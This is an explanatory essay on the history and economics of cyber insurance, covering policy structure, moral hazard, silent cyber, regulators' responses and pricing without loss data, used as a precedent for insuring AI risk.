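# Cyber insurance as a precedent for insuring AI risk

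## What cyber insurance is and why it is compared with insurance for AI

Cyber insurance covers losses caused by attacks on computer systems or by failures of those systems. Firms buy it as a separate policy or add it to an existing one. Insurers began selling it in the mid-to-late 1990s, at first to cover claims against firms over online content or data leaks. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion in 2025, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013. The 2025 total is still only around 1% of the revenue of property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability. Big companies are the main buyers. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have a policy, compared with 5–10% of those with less than $10 million.

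Cyber insurers started with almost no record of past losses, and the risk they covered kept changing. Insurers are now in much the same position with AI, which is why lawyers, economists and officials often look to the cyber market for guidance.

### What a policy pays for

Cyber insurance policies now typically cover both first-party losses, which fall on the policyholder (the firm that bought the insurance), and third-party losses, which arise from the policyholder's legal liability to other people. Suppose criminals break into a furniture maker's network and lock its order system for eight days. The income the firm loses in those days is a first-party loss. If the criminals also copy the personal details of 40,000 customers, and some of those customers sue, the lawyers' fees and any settlement are a third-party loss.

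The FTC's *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for small businesses from the US consumer protection agency, gives a fuller list. Its first-party list includes recovering lost data, letters and call centres for affected customers, extortion payments, and specialists who work out how the attackers got in. Its third-party list includes payments to consumers, litigation, judgments and the cost of answering regulators.

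Lawsuits did much to create the demand for cyber insurance. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell residents when their personal data had leaked, and people who were notified began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people.

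### What the premium has to cover

A firm with a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000 has an expected loss of $10,000 a year (2% of $500,000). An insurer has to charge more than that to pay staff and brokers, hold money back for bad years and earn a profit. If its target loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) is 50%, the premium, or yearly price of the policy, is $20,000. The firm may be glad to pay double its expected loss because it can manage $20,000 a year, but losing $500,000 all at once might put it out of business.

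A limit caps what the policy pays, so with a limit of $400,000 the firm bears the last $100,000 of its loss. An exclusion removes a cause or kind of loss from coverage altogether. If the policy excludes failures of the public power supply and one of these failures brings the network down, the firm gets nothing.

With 1,000 such firms, the insurer collects $20 million and expects 20 claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent of one another, the number of claims will not vary much from year to year. Thirty or more claims, a loss ratio of at least 75%, should occur about one year in fifty. But if 100 of the firms rely on the same supplier and its failure costs each of them $500,000, the insurer owes $50 million, or two and a half years of premiums, for one event. Insurers protect themselves by buying reinsurance. They give part of the premium to another insurer, which agrees to pay,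 for instance, whatever claims exceed $15 million in a year.

In practice, the 2% chance of a loss depends on what the firm does, and insurance can change what the firm does. Suppose the firm spends $3,000 a year on tested, offline backups, and that the chance of the loss would be 3% without them. An uninsured firm keeps the backups, because dropping them would save $3,000 but add $5,000 to its expected loss. A firm with full cover at a fixed premium drops them and saves the $3,000, while the insurer bears the extra $5,000 in expected losses and its loss ratio rises from 50% to 75%. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A real firm seldom stops taking care altogether, because it also loses things that a policy does not give back, such as its managers' time.

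Adverse selection occurs before a policy is signed, when riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. Suppose half the firms have a 1% chance of the loss and half have a 3% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone $20,000. That is four times the safer firms' expected loss, so many of them decline. The riskier firms stay because the price is low for their risk. Once only riskier firms remain, the insurer has to charge $30,000 to get back to its target, which gives the safer firms even less reason to return.

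### How an insurer can change what a firm does

Insurers have several ways to push back:

- They can vary the price. If a firm with tested backups pays $20,000 and a firm without them pays $30,000, nobody drops a $3,000 measure to save money.
- They can set conditions, and sell no policy until the firm has the backups or some other security control in place.
- They can monitor the firm while the policy runs.
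- They can leave part of the loss with the firm through a deductible, the amount that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. In the example it would take a deductible of more than $300,000 to make the backups worth keeping on that ground alone, and there would not be much insurance left.
- They can refuse to insure the firm, or refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke the terms or gave false answers when it applied.

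Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, add slower methods, including advice on preventing losses, research, and lobbying for public safety rules. Most of these tools require the insurer to have information. To offer the right discount for backups, the insurer has to know that they cut the chance of a loss from 3% to 2% and check whether a particular firm has them.

Legal scholars use the phrase "regulation by insurance" for the idea that insurers who price, monitor and set conditions in this way can reduce harm much as a government regulator would. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the insurer's efforts must reduce harm by more than moral hazard adds to it, compared with a world in which firms face markets and lawsuits uninsured. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance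 business.) In the example, the uninsured firm has a 2% chance of a loss and the carelessly insured firm 3%. An insurer that brings the figure down to 2.5% benefits, but the firm is still less safe than it would have been without a policy. The insurer has to get below 2%, perhaps by pointing out a cheap precaution the firm had never heard of.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case that insurers can do this, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers have both the motive and the means. Once a firm has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the savings from every covered loss that does not happen. The insurer also sees claims from many policyholders, so it can learn which precautions work when a single firm cannot. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they have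 often taken 20% off the premium of owners who fit an anti-theft tracking device. Fire insurance is the most common example. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts safety codes that state and local governments turn into law.

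Insurers in some other lines do much less to prevent losses than fire insurers do. Baker and Swedloff describe research on the policies that protect company directors from shareholder lawsuits, where insurers gave no discounts for specific precautions and did not require any preventive measures. One senior figure in that business recalled sending a customer detailed recommendations, which the customer returned because it did not want them in its files. Insurers in every line have these tools, but how much they use them varies a great deal.

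### The hope of 2012

People expected cyber insurers to follow the fire insurers before there was much evidence either way. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, trace this expectation to a 2001 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who pictured a world where every organisation bought network insurance and earned discounts for running safer software. According to a 2010 review of the research, nobody had analysed such expectations rigorously, and there was no known quantitative empirical work on the market.

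The US Department of Homeland Security, whose remit includes protecting the country's critical infrastructure, wanted a bigger cyber insurance market because it expected this to spread good security. On 22 October 2012, it brought 60 people to Arlington, Virginia: insurers, corporate risk managers, security specialists, academics, infrastructure operators and civil servants. According to the official readout, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), the purpose was to find out what stopped insurers from offering more relevant policies to more customers at lower cost.

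In Schwarcz and Wolff's reconstruction, officials and industry both thought that insurers were better placed for the job than government. Insurers' claims data would show them which controls stopped attacks, and they could reward those controls with lower premiums. They also renewed their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

The participants named several obstacles. Insurers lacked loss data, so cover for first-party losses was expensive and rare. Many firms wrongly believed that their ordinary business policies already protected them. Insurers feared that a "cyber hurricane" would overwhelm them with claims before they had built up reserves. Tyler Moore, the computer scientist who later wrote with Woods, told the meeting that moral hazard and adverse selection were not the main barriers. He was more worried that so few people understood how much relying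 on the same few platforms linked everyone's risks.

Even the comparison with fire was criticised. Jason Averill, who led fire safety engineering at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that fire is largely a matter of physics and its statistics are stable enough to predict next year's losses. Arson, about 7% of US fires, is the exception, but he described most arsonists as unsophisticated juveniles whose fires reach a building or two. Hackers are usually skilled, they change their methods as defences change, and one attack can reach millions of machines. This seems a serious objection to the whole model, because security measures can stop working as hackers adapt, whereas a sprinkler that works this year will also work next year.

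The department held more workshops until 2014 and then convened insurers and corporate security chiefs to design a shared, anonymous store of incident data, though it did not build one. In March 2016, Thomas Finan, who had led the effort, told a congressional committee that the hope had been that brokers and underwriters (the insurers' staff who decide whom to cover, and at what price) would identify the cybersecurity equivalent of fire sprinklers (Finan 2016, *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management*). He said they had not done so yet but might one day. Several underwriters were still asking whether firms that used the government's security framework had fewer losses than other firms, and which controls they should write into their contracts.

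### Why cyber is the comparison for AI

Insurance for AI covers losses that AI systems cause to the firms using them or to other people, such as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost because its chatbot made a false statement. CSIS calls cyber the dominant working analogy within the insurance industry, ahead of nuclear power or terrorism. Computer systems and AI were both new to insurers when firms began to depend on them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says cyber policies are hard to price because data is scarce and the threat changes constantly, and both problems apply at least as strongly to AI. Data on harm from AI comes mostly from voluntary and public reports, and companies have good reasons to keep their failures quiet. AI systems also change so quickly that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Thousands of firms now build on a handful of AI models,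 just as they share a handful of operating systems and cloud providers, so one defect could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

People draw opposite lessons from the comparison. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did, while Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that it will make AI any safer. Much of the disagreement is about what happened in the cyber market. One set of questions is whether insurers could set workable prices without a loss history, whether those prices reflected a firm's security, and whether insurers could tell careful applicants from careless ones. Another is whether insured firms went on to suffer fewer or smaller attacks, or merely had their legal bills paid. A third is whether insurers kept selling policies and paying claims when ransomware losses jumped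 or a single failure affected many policyholders at once. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises a similar question about AI, asking whether outside verification of AI systems will fill the gap in trust or turn into box-ticking.

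## How cyber cover separated from ordinary business policies

Before 1997, a company worried about hackers could only hope that its existing policies would cover an attack. These usually included property insurance for its buildings and machines, general liability insurance for harm it did to others, and perhaps crime insurance for theft. Steve Haase, an insurance agent, noticed that his clients held a lot of data that none of these policies had been written to cover. He recalled in Insurance Journal's *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (2018) that no insurer was interested until he visited a friend at AIG, a large US insurer, who happened to need a new product that year. They launched the Internet Security Liability policy on 15 April 1997 at a risk managers' convention in Honolulu.

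The policy covered only third-party losses. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, according to getAbstract's summary of Wolff's 2022 history of cyber insurance, *Cyberinsurance Policy*.

Other insurers soon followed but disagreed about what they were insuring. Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, call the years from 1997 to 2006 the experimental stage and describe three competing ideas. Leib Dodell at the insurer Chubb expected most claims to come from what firms published online, such as libel. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover the income a firm loses when attackers knock its website offline by flooding it with traffic. Emily Freeman and her colleagues at the broker Marsh designed a policy for downtime from hacking, fraud and viruses, with some cover for liability and privacy. Stolen personal data became the main source of claims in the next decade, which neither Dodell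 nor Sagalow had predicted. Lost income did come to matter, as Sagalow expected, but about twenty years later and because of a different kind of attack.

Insurers' wrong guesses did little damage because they sold few policies and kept the limits low. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover around 2000 at a loss ratio of 11%. By late 2005 the whole market was worth about $350 million, according to The CIP Report's *The State of the Cyber Insurance Industry* (2007).

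### Why ordinary policies stopped covering data

According to the 2012 workshop, firms commonly made the mistake of thinking their ordinary policies already covered cyber losses. The mistake was understandable. A property policy pays for physical loss or damage, and a virus that wipes a company's servers has arguably damaged them. A general liability policy pays for injuries and damage to other people's tangible property, but also for some non-physical wrongs, such as publishing private information. A customer whose details end up on a criminal website might well say that the company had let them be published.

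US courts had to decide how the wording of older business policies applied to cyber losses. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power failure had erased programming from a computer distributor's machines, and a federal court in Arizona counted this as physical damage. In *Zurich v. Sony* (2014), a New York judge ruled that Sony's insurers did not have to defend it in lawsuits over the theft of PlayStation customers' data, because hackers, not Sony, had released the data. Insurers won such cases more often than policyholders did, according to *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy* (Talesh, 2022), a review of Wolff's book.

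Insurers did not want to rely on judges, so they also changed the wording of their policies. In 2014 ISO, the company that publishes the standard forms many US insurers use, issued data breach exclusions that an insurer could attach to a general liability policy. A firm that wanted this cover back had to buy it separately. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, attributes North America's dominance of the market to these tighter terms and to its early breach notification laws.

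### How notification laws created buyers

Before California's 2002 notification law, SB 1386, a company that lost 40,000 customer records could keep quiet, and customers who didn't know about the loss could not sue. Afterwards, the company had to pay for 40,000 letters informing potential plaintiffs of the loss. The law thus moved part of the cost from the customers to the company, which could insure against it.

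More than half of US states had passed similar laws by 2007. Thefts of 45.6 million payment card numbers from the retail group TJX and more than 100 million from Heartland Payment Systems came to light in the same period. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, also attributes much of the demand for cyber insurance to growing security risks and the need to comply with new corporate legislation.

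Cyber cover took a stable form at about the same time. The earliest cyber policy that researchers found in the filings of the three largest US states dates from 2007. It was an "admitted" policy, meaning that state regulators had approved its wording and price and the insurer could not freely change them. Woods and Wolff date the start of the data breach stage to that year. Nearly all the policies in the filings covered lawyers, settlements, regulators' penalties and notification letters, but only some covered lost income, damaged data or ransoms.

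Big companies were already the main buyers. They held the most payment card data, which made them the best targets, and they feared class actions. They also wanted limits of $50 million or more, which no insurer wanted to provide alone, so brokers stacked policies into "towers". One insurer might pay the first $10 million above the deductible, another the next $15 million, and a third the $25 million after that. The retailer Target had put together $100 million of cover from several insurers when hackers breached it in 2013, but others had turned down its requests for more. Insurers pulled back after that breach. A business that might once have found $300–350 million of cover could often get no more than about $250 million in 2014.

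### From lawsuits to ransoms and lost income

From 2018 the largest losses came from ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. A furniture maker with a few thousand customers is of little interest to a thief who wants payment cards, but a ransomware gang can still make money from it because it needs its order system. Small firms with no valuable data therefore had a reason to buy cyber insurance, and firms of every size began to care about cover for lost income and extortion.

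Many insurers already had these clauses in their policies, so the biggest change was in the kind of claim they received. Lost income now makes up 51% of the cost of ransomware claims, according to figures from the reinsurer Munich Re that Currat and colleagues cite. But AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, found third-party liability claims rising again in the US in 2025, as Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims* (2026) reports.

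### How silent cyber builds up

While this separate market grew, insurers' other policies still exposed them to a large amount of cyber risk they had not decided to take on. Insurers call this "silent" or "non-affirmative" cyber, meaning cover that a policy neither explicitly grants nor explicitly excludes.

An insurer writes a property policy that pays for damage from any cause it does not exclude. Years later, a new cause emerges, such as malware that ruins factory controls. The insurer renews the policy with the same wording and premium, and does not count it as cyber business. When malware then damages the policyholder's factory, the policyholder argues that the policy covers the loss because no exclusion mentions malware.

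Suppose an insurer has 200 cyber policies with limits of $1 million each. Its directors believe the worst possible cyber event would cost it $200 million, and they buy reinsurance on that basis. The insurer also has 4,000 property policies with limits of $10 million each and no mention of malware. If one piece of malware shuts down 5% of those property customers and each claims $3 million, the insurer faces another $600 million in claims from a risk it charged no premium for. It can fight the claims in court, but its customers will then not know for years whether they were covered.

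In 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread around the world. Around 85% of the insured losses were claimed on property policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyber attacks.

### How British regulators ended the silence

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, began looking into the problem before NotPetya, with an industry review between October 2015 and June 2016. It set out its expectations in July 2017. Its *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) tells insurers to find the silent exposure in all their property and casualty business and reduce whatever they did not intend to take on. It suggests that they charge for the risk and cover it openly, exclude it, or cap it with a specific limit. An insurer may still provide the cover without charging for it, but its board has to confirm that somebody has properly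 assessed the possible losses. The PRA also wanted boards to see stress tests for events as rare as one in 200 years, including losses across several products.

This was guidance on managing risk, and insurers moved slowly. A PRA survey in 2018 found that they still had work to do. Their explanations included "challenging market conditions" and pressure from brokers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating 'silent cyber' in 2019* (2019). The excuse is reasonable, because an insurer that adds an exclusion when its rivals do not offers less for the same money, and a broker can take the customer elsewhere. Each insurer might therefore want clear wording and still wait for the others to go first.

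Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers underwrite large and unusual risks, could make them all change their policies together. On 4 July 2019 it issued a bulletin, Dunn (2019), *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, which required every policy either to cover cyber losses or to exclude them. Property policies, including those for nuclear plants, power stations, yachts, fine art and racehorses, had to comply from 1 January 2020. Liability policies and reinsurance treaties followed in two later phases. Cyber losses included those from accidents, such as lost data, as well as from attacks. Where local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to count the risk as covered when it calculated its exposure.

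Insurers could comply with the order by either covering or excluding cyber risk. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* offered model wording, which members were free to amend. Property insurers mainly responded by excluding cyber risk, which created a new gap in cover. If hackers override the controls of a furnace and it explodes, the property policy now excludes the damage as a cyber loss, while the cyber policy generally excludes physical damage because property insurers had always covered it. A few insurers have begun to sell "cyber physical damage" policies for such cases. A similar gap can arise when a criminal talks an employee into sending money without breaking into any system. Insurers often treat this as a matter for crime insurance.

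Silent cyber has shrunk a great deal but not disappeared. In 2022 the PRA tested insurers against three hypothetical disasters: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a ransomware epidemic. About 7% of the losses in each came from silent cover, well below the share in its 2019 test. In Bermuda, a centre for reinsurance, half of the insurance groups still report some silent cyber exposure.

### How large the separate market became

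The best US figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators and collects a yearly filing on cyber business. The totals below for 2020 to 2024 are from its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The 2025 total is from the 2026 edition, as reported in Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). All the totals include foreign insurers that sell in the US.

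| Year | US cyber premiums | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | +21% |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | +61% |
| 2022 | $9.69 billion | +48% |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | +2% |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | −7% |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | +3.5% |

Some sources give about $16 billion as the world total for cyber premiums and others give it as the US total, but only the world figure can be right. Munich Re estimates worldwide premiums at $15.3 billion for 2024. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports Munich Re's estimate for 2025 as more than $16 billion. The NAIC totals for the US are about 60% of these estimates in both years, which is consistent with Currat and colleagues' estimate of around two thirds for North America as a whole.

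Even the small recovery in 2025 may partly reflect a bookkeeping change. The insurer Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to a US one, and AM Best considers the market basically flat without this change. NAIC data for US-based insurers support this view. Their total premiums rose by about $380 million, while Beazley's alone rose by about $386 million.

Cyber cover has also separated less completely by number of policies than by premium. Of the 5.84 million cyber policies that US-based insurers had in force in 2025, 62.8% were endorsements, which are small additions to another business policy. These brought in only 3.9% of the premium, or roughly $80 a year each, compared with about $2,300 for a primary cyber policy. Most US policyholders with cyber cover still have it as an extra on an ordinary policy, though insurers chose the wording deliberately.

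Estimates of the total losses that cyber insurance might cover are much weaker. Currat and colleagues report a range from around $1 trillion to above $10 trillion a year worldwide. The estimates differ because researchers use different methods and because indirect losses, such as a damaged reputation or a supplier's lost orders, are hard to measure. Cybersecurity Ventures, a source of some of the largest estimates, forecasts $12.2 trillion a year by 2031 for crime alone. The common claim that insurance covers about 1% of the total can only fit the bottom of the range, because 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, six times what all cyber insurers collect in premiums. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) gives the NAIC's range as $1 billion to $10 billion, which must be a slip for trillions, since US-based insurers alone had cyber losses of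 about $4 billion in 2025.

### How much of this has happened again with AI

The problem of silent cover has recurred with AI. Insurers and regulators now speak of "silent AI", because a loss involving AI could lead to a claim under cyber, professional liability, directors' liability, property or product liability policies that do not mention it. Larry Harb, who runs the insurance firm IT Risk Managers, says in Harrington's *Cyber Insurance* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Rough Notes, that some cyber policies have started to address AI but "most are still silent on the topic".

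Insurers disagree about how much this matters. Munich Re considers the AI risks in traditional cyber policies manageable and sees no need for broad exclusions yet. This seems right for attacks. If a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email and then steals customer data, the firm has suffered an ordinary data breach, which its cyber insurer already prices. Munich Re's view is less reassuring when a chatbot gives a customer false advice without any attack or outage. Munich Re itself lists liability for wrong output and tampering with a model or its training data among the risks that policy terms often fail to capture.

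Exclusions have also appeared for AI, and much sooner than they did for cyber. ISO's exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, took effect in January 2026. Like its data breach exclusions of 2014, they are optional clauses for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower one removes only that last category. How much cover firms lose will depend on how many insurers add these clauses. The data breach exclusions came 17 years after the first cyber policy, whereas the AI exclusions came a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT, probably because insurers had learned from cyber that waiting is expensive.

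London has been slower. Lloyd's has warned that AI raises new questions about coverage and that underwriters do not always make clear whether they intend their cyber policies to cover liability, according to Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors and uncertainty*. The warning is not an order with a deadline, as the 2019 bulletin was. Bermuda's regulator has gone somewhat further and expects insurers to work out how their policies treat losses from AI and to include any material exposure in the risk assessments they submit.

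Few policies cover AI by name. Munich Re sells one called aiSure, and AXA XL offers a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy. The cyber insurance market was already 17 years old when ISO excluded data breaches in 2014, and a large company could replace the lost cover there. Insurers could together provide $250 million of cover to a single buyer. AI exclusions are arriving before a comparable market has developed, so a company that loses AI cover in 2026 has far fewer options for replacing it and may end up uninsured.

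AI insurance most clearly lacks a counterpart to SB 1386, the California law that requires firms to notify people whose personal data has been breached. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of a faulty model does not have to tell them about the fault, so few of them will sue over it. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, found that many firms say they want generative AI cover, especially medium and large companies in technology and finance. But saying so does not commit a company to buying it, and cyber insurance had existed for five years before California gave firms a legal reason to buy it.

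## How insurers set prices without a loss history

In the earlier example, an insurer charged $20,000 because it knew a firm had a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000. In older lines of insurance, such as fire or motor, actuaries (the statisticians who set insurers' prices) work out these figures from past claims. They divide the number of claims by the number of policies to get the frequency, then multiply it by the average cost of a claim, the severity, to get the expected loss per policy. They then adjust for rising costs and claims still open, and add a loading for expenses and profit. They also compare groups of customers to work out how prices should differ. If wooden houses burn twice as often as brick ones and the fires cost about the same, owners of wooden houses should pay about twice as much.

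The method needs a lot of claims. The 1,000 firms in the earlier example should make about 20 claims a year, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 12 to 28. An insurer judging by that one year might estimate the risk at anywhere from 1.2% to 2.8%. With 100,000 firms, the range narrows to 1.9–2.1%.

Cyber insurers had few claims to base prices on. According to insurers' filings compiled by the Insurance Services Office (ISO, 2017), 128 insurers collected about $1.4 billion in US cyber premiums. Their overall loss ratio was 54%, but individual insurers' ratios ranged from 0% to 1,524%. An insurer with a 0% loss ratio could not tell whether its customers were careful or lucky.

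### Why past claims were a poor guide

*Assessment of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2019), a draft by economists at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cites a survey in which insurers had an average of seven years of cyber claims data. People who model floods and other natural hazards have more than a hundred years of data.

Many attacks also went unreported. Verizon's 2018 count of large incidents included 22,429 in the public sector, which has clear reporting rules, and only 1,033 in the private sector. Underreporting by private companies probably explains part of that gap. In a more recent survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 71% of security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland said they might not report a breach. Some policyholders do not tell their insurer, because a claim can lead to an investigation that damages their reputation. Unclaimed losses cost the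 insurer nothing, but they make the risk look smaller than it is, so the insurer will have charged too little if customers start to claim.

Past claims also become a less reliable guide to future losses as attackers adapt, a problem raised at the 2012 workshop. If an insurer gives firms a discount for a security control because firms with it had a third fewer claims last year, the discount will be too large once attackers find a way around the control.

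Cyber data also goes out of date quickly. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate, based on partial data, that the median annual loss from cyber incidents rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million in 15 years. At that rate, about 20% a year, losses grow to about two and a half times their size in five years. An actuary can correct for steady growth, but not for a new kind of loss. An insurer with perfect records of stolen payment cards up to 2014 would have known little about what ransomware would cost.

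### What insurers told their regulators

The best evidence on how insurers priced cyber policies without a loss history comes from their regulatory filings. US states require that rates not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", and an insurer in the regulated ("admitted") market must file its policy wording, application form and pricing method. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 69 contained a separate pricing schedule, and in 56 the insurer explained to the regulator how it had arrived at its prices.

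Many of the explanations began by admitting that there was no reliable loss data. Insurers then used whatever they could find:

- Some used outside reports. One insurer took its claim frequencies from surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime, and based some of its costs on a 2003 business journal.
- Some borrowed from other lines of insurance. One used ten years of trends in fiduciary liability, which covers people who mismanage things like pension plans, because those policies had similar limits. Another took its charges for higher limits from professional liability.
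- Some copied their competitors, or adjusted competitors' rates using their own judgment.
- Others relied on their underwriters' experience, or appeared to guess. One set its deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level".

Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that copying competitors' prices is common and appropriate. In slides on the research, they paraphrase one insurer's explanation as "We're using someone else's guess." Copying makes sense for a newcomer, since a rival's prices may reflect claims the newcomer has never seen. But if the rival was also guessing, the same mistake spreads through the market, and prices look better founded than they are because they are similar.

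A loss ratio of 54% suggests that these guessed prices were high enough on average, and an insurer can survive for years on a rough average price. But to reward good security, it has to know how much less one firm should pay than another, which it can't work out from the average.

The filings contain less information about the largest buyers, because insurers sell a sizeable part of US cyber cover outside the admitted market, where they do not have to file their rates.

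### How the formulas worked

The simplest method was a flat rate, used mostly for small businesses, that was the same whatever the customer's industry or security. One insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium, so it divided $99.60 by 0.65 and charged $153. Of the 69 schedules, 15 used a flat rate, and another 4 added only a rough grouping by hazard.

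The other 50 started with a base rate that depended on the firm's size, usually its revenue or assets, and multiplied it by a series of factors. In 39 of these, some of the factors depended on the firm's answers to questions about security.

For example, a group of medical clinics with $180 million in assets wants a $5 million limit. The numbers below come from tables in the slides and may not all be from one insurer. The security factor is the middle of its permitted range.

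| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for $100–250 million in assets, with a $1 million limit | | $7,000 |
| Raise the limit to $5 million | × 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Health care | × 1.20 | $25,091 |
| Has a written security policy and reviews it every year | × 0.85 | $21,327 |

A policy with a $5 million limit costs only about three times as much as one with a $1 million limit, because a $5 million loss is much rarer than a $1 million loss. A cyber insurer could not know how much rarer it was for hacks. An insurer that copied the price ratio from professional liability was assuming that big hacks are as rare relative to small ones as big malpractice claims are relative to small claims.

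The sector factor ran from 0.85 for accountants, farmers and builders to 1.20 for hospitals, universities and data brokers. The security factor depended on whether the firm had a written security policy and whether it kept the policy up to date. Firms that answered yes to both questions got a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, those that answered yes to one got 0.95 to 1.05, and those that answered no to both got 1.10 to 1.20. The underwriter chose the exact number within the range. A full formula from California also included factors for the deductible, the type of data, governance, payment card controls and past claims, among others.

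### How little good security was worth

Without a written policy, the clinics would pay $28,854 (using the middle factor of 1.15), so having one saves them about $7,500 a year. That easily covers the cost of writing a document, but not the cost of a serious improvement in security. If a new intrusion detection system cost $100,000, a discount of the same size would take about 13 years to cover it.

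Pain and Romanosky give the similar example of a firm that can save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit, which they consider unlikely to change its behaviour, especially if the required control costs $100,000. If anything, the example overstates the incentive. At the base rates above, firms with up to $1 billion in assets paid between $5,000 and $11,000 for a $1 million limit, so hardly any of them could have saved $10,000. Typical premiums at the time of the filing study were $10,000 to $25,000, so even saving the whole premium would not have covered the cost of the control in the first year.

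The discount does not have to cover the full cost of a security control, because the firm also avoids losses that its policy would not pay for. Several factors can also combine to make a large difference. If four security factors each ranged from 0.85 to 1.15 and were multiplied together, the worst firm's premium would be more than three times the best firm's. But a filing only shows what an insurer may charge. CISA's economists thought that premiums in 2018 reflected competition more than differences in risk. In later data from a large broker, Dingchen Ning found that firms' security scores had little effect on their premiums.

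Insurers also did not know which controls worked, which was a good reason not to offer bigger discounts. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022), a presentation to a US Labor Department council, suggested combining application forms with claims to find out. This would take a lot of data. For example, if tested backups cut the yearly chance of a loss from 3% to 2%, an insurer would need to follow about 3,800 firms with them and 3,800 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate covers a single control and assumes the two groups are otherwise alike.

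### Attempts to pool the data

Few insurers had enough customers to rely on their own data, so it made sense to share. A Homeland Security group was designing a shared store of incident data and described its benefits in *The Value Proposition for a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015). It wrote two more papers, on what data to collect and how to overcome firms' reluctance to contribute. The government asked for public comments in March 2016, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance* page. The group then shortened its list of data points to make contributing easier. By July 2019 there was still no prototype, and nobody had contributed any data. CISA later planned to restart the group with a Stanford laboratory that would link losses to security controls.

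Everyone benefits from a shared database, but each contributor bears the burden and risk of supplying its own data. A firm that reports an attack may reveal its weaknesses, and an insurer that shares its claims data gives up an advantage over its competitors.

Sharing data within a smaller, private group avoids some of these problems. In 2021 leading cyber insurers, including AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Travelers, set up CyberAcuView to pool their data and expertise. Some insurers have also grown enough to have a useful claims history of their own. At-Bay, a US cyber insurer, based its 2026 InsurSec Report on more than 100,000 policy years of claims. That is enough to measure overall claim frequency quite precisely, though the older data still goes out of date.

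Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its legal deadline of October 2025 (EDUCAUSE, *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations*). After more public meetings in June 2026, the agency expected to finish the rule in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but it was still pending on 4 September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, the reports will go to CISA, so insurers will benefit only if the agency releases them in a form that connects attacks to their costs and to the victims' security.

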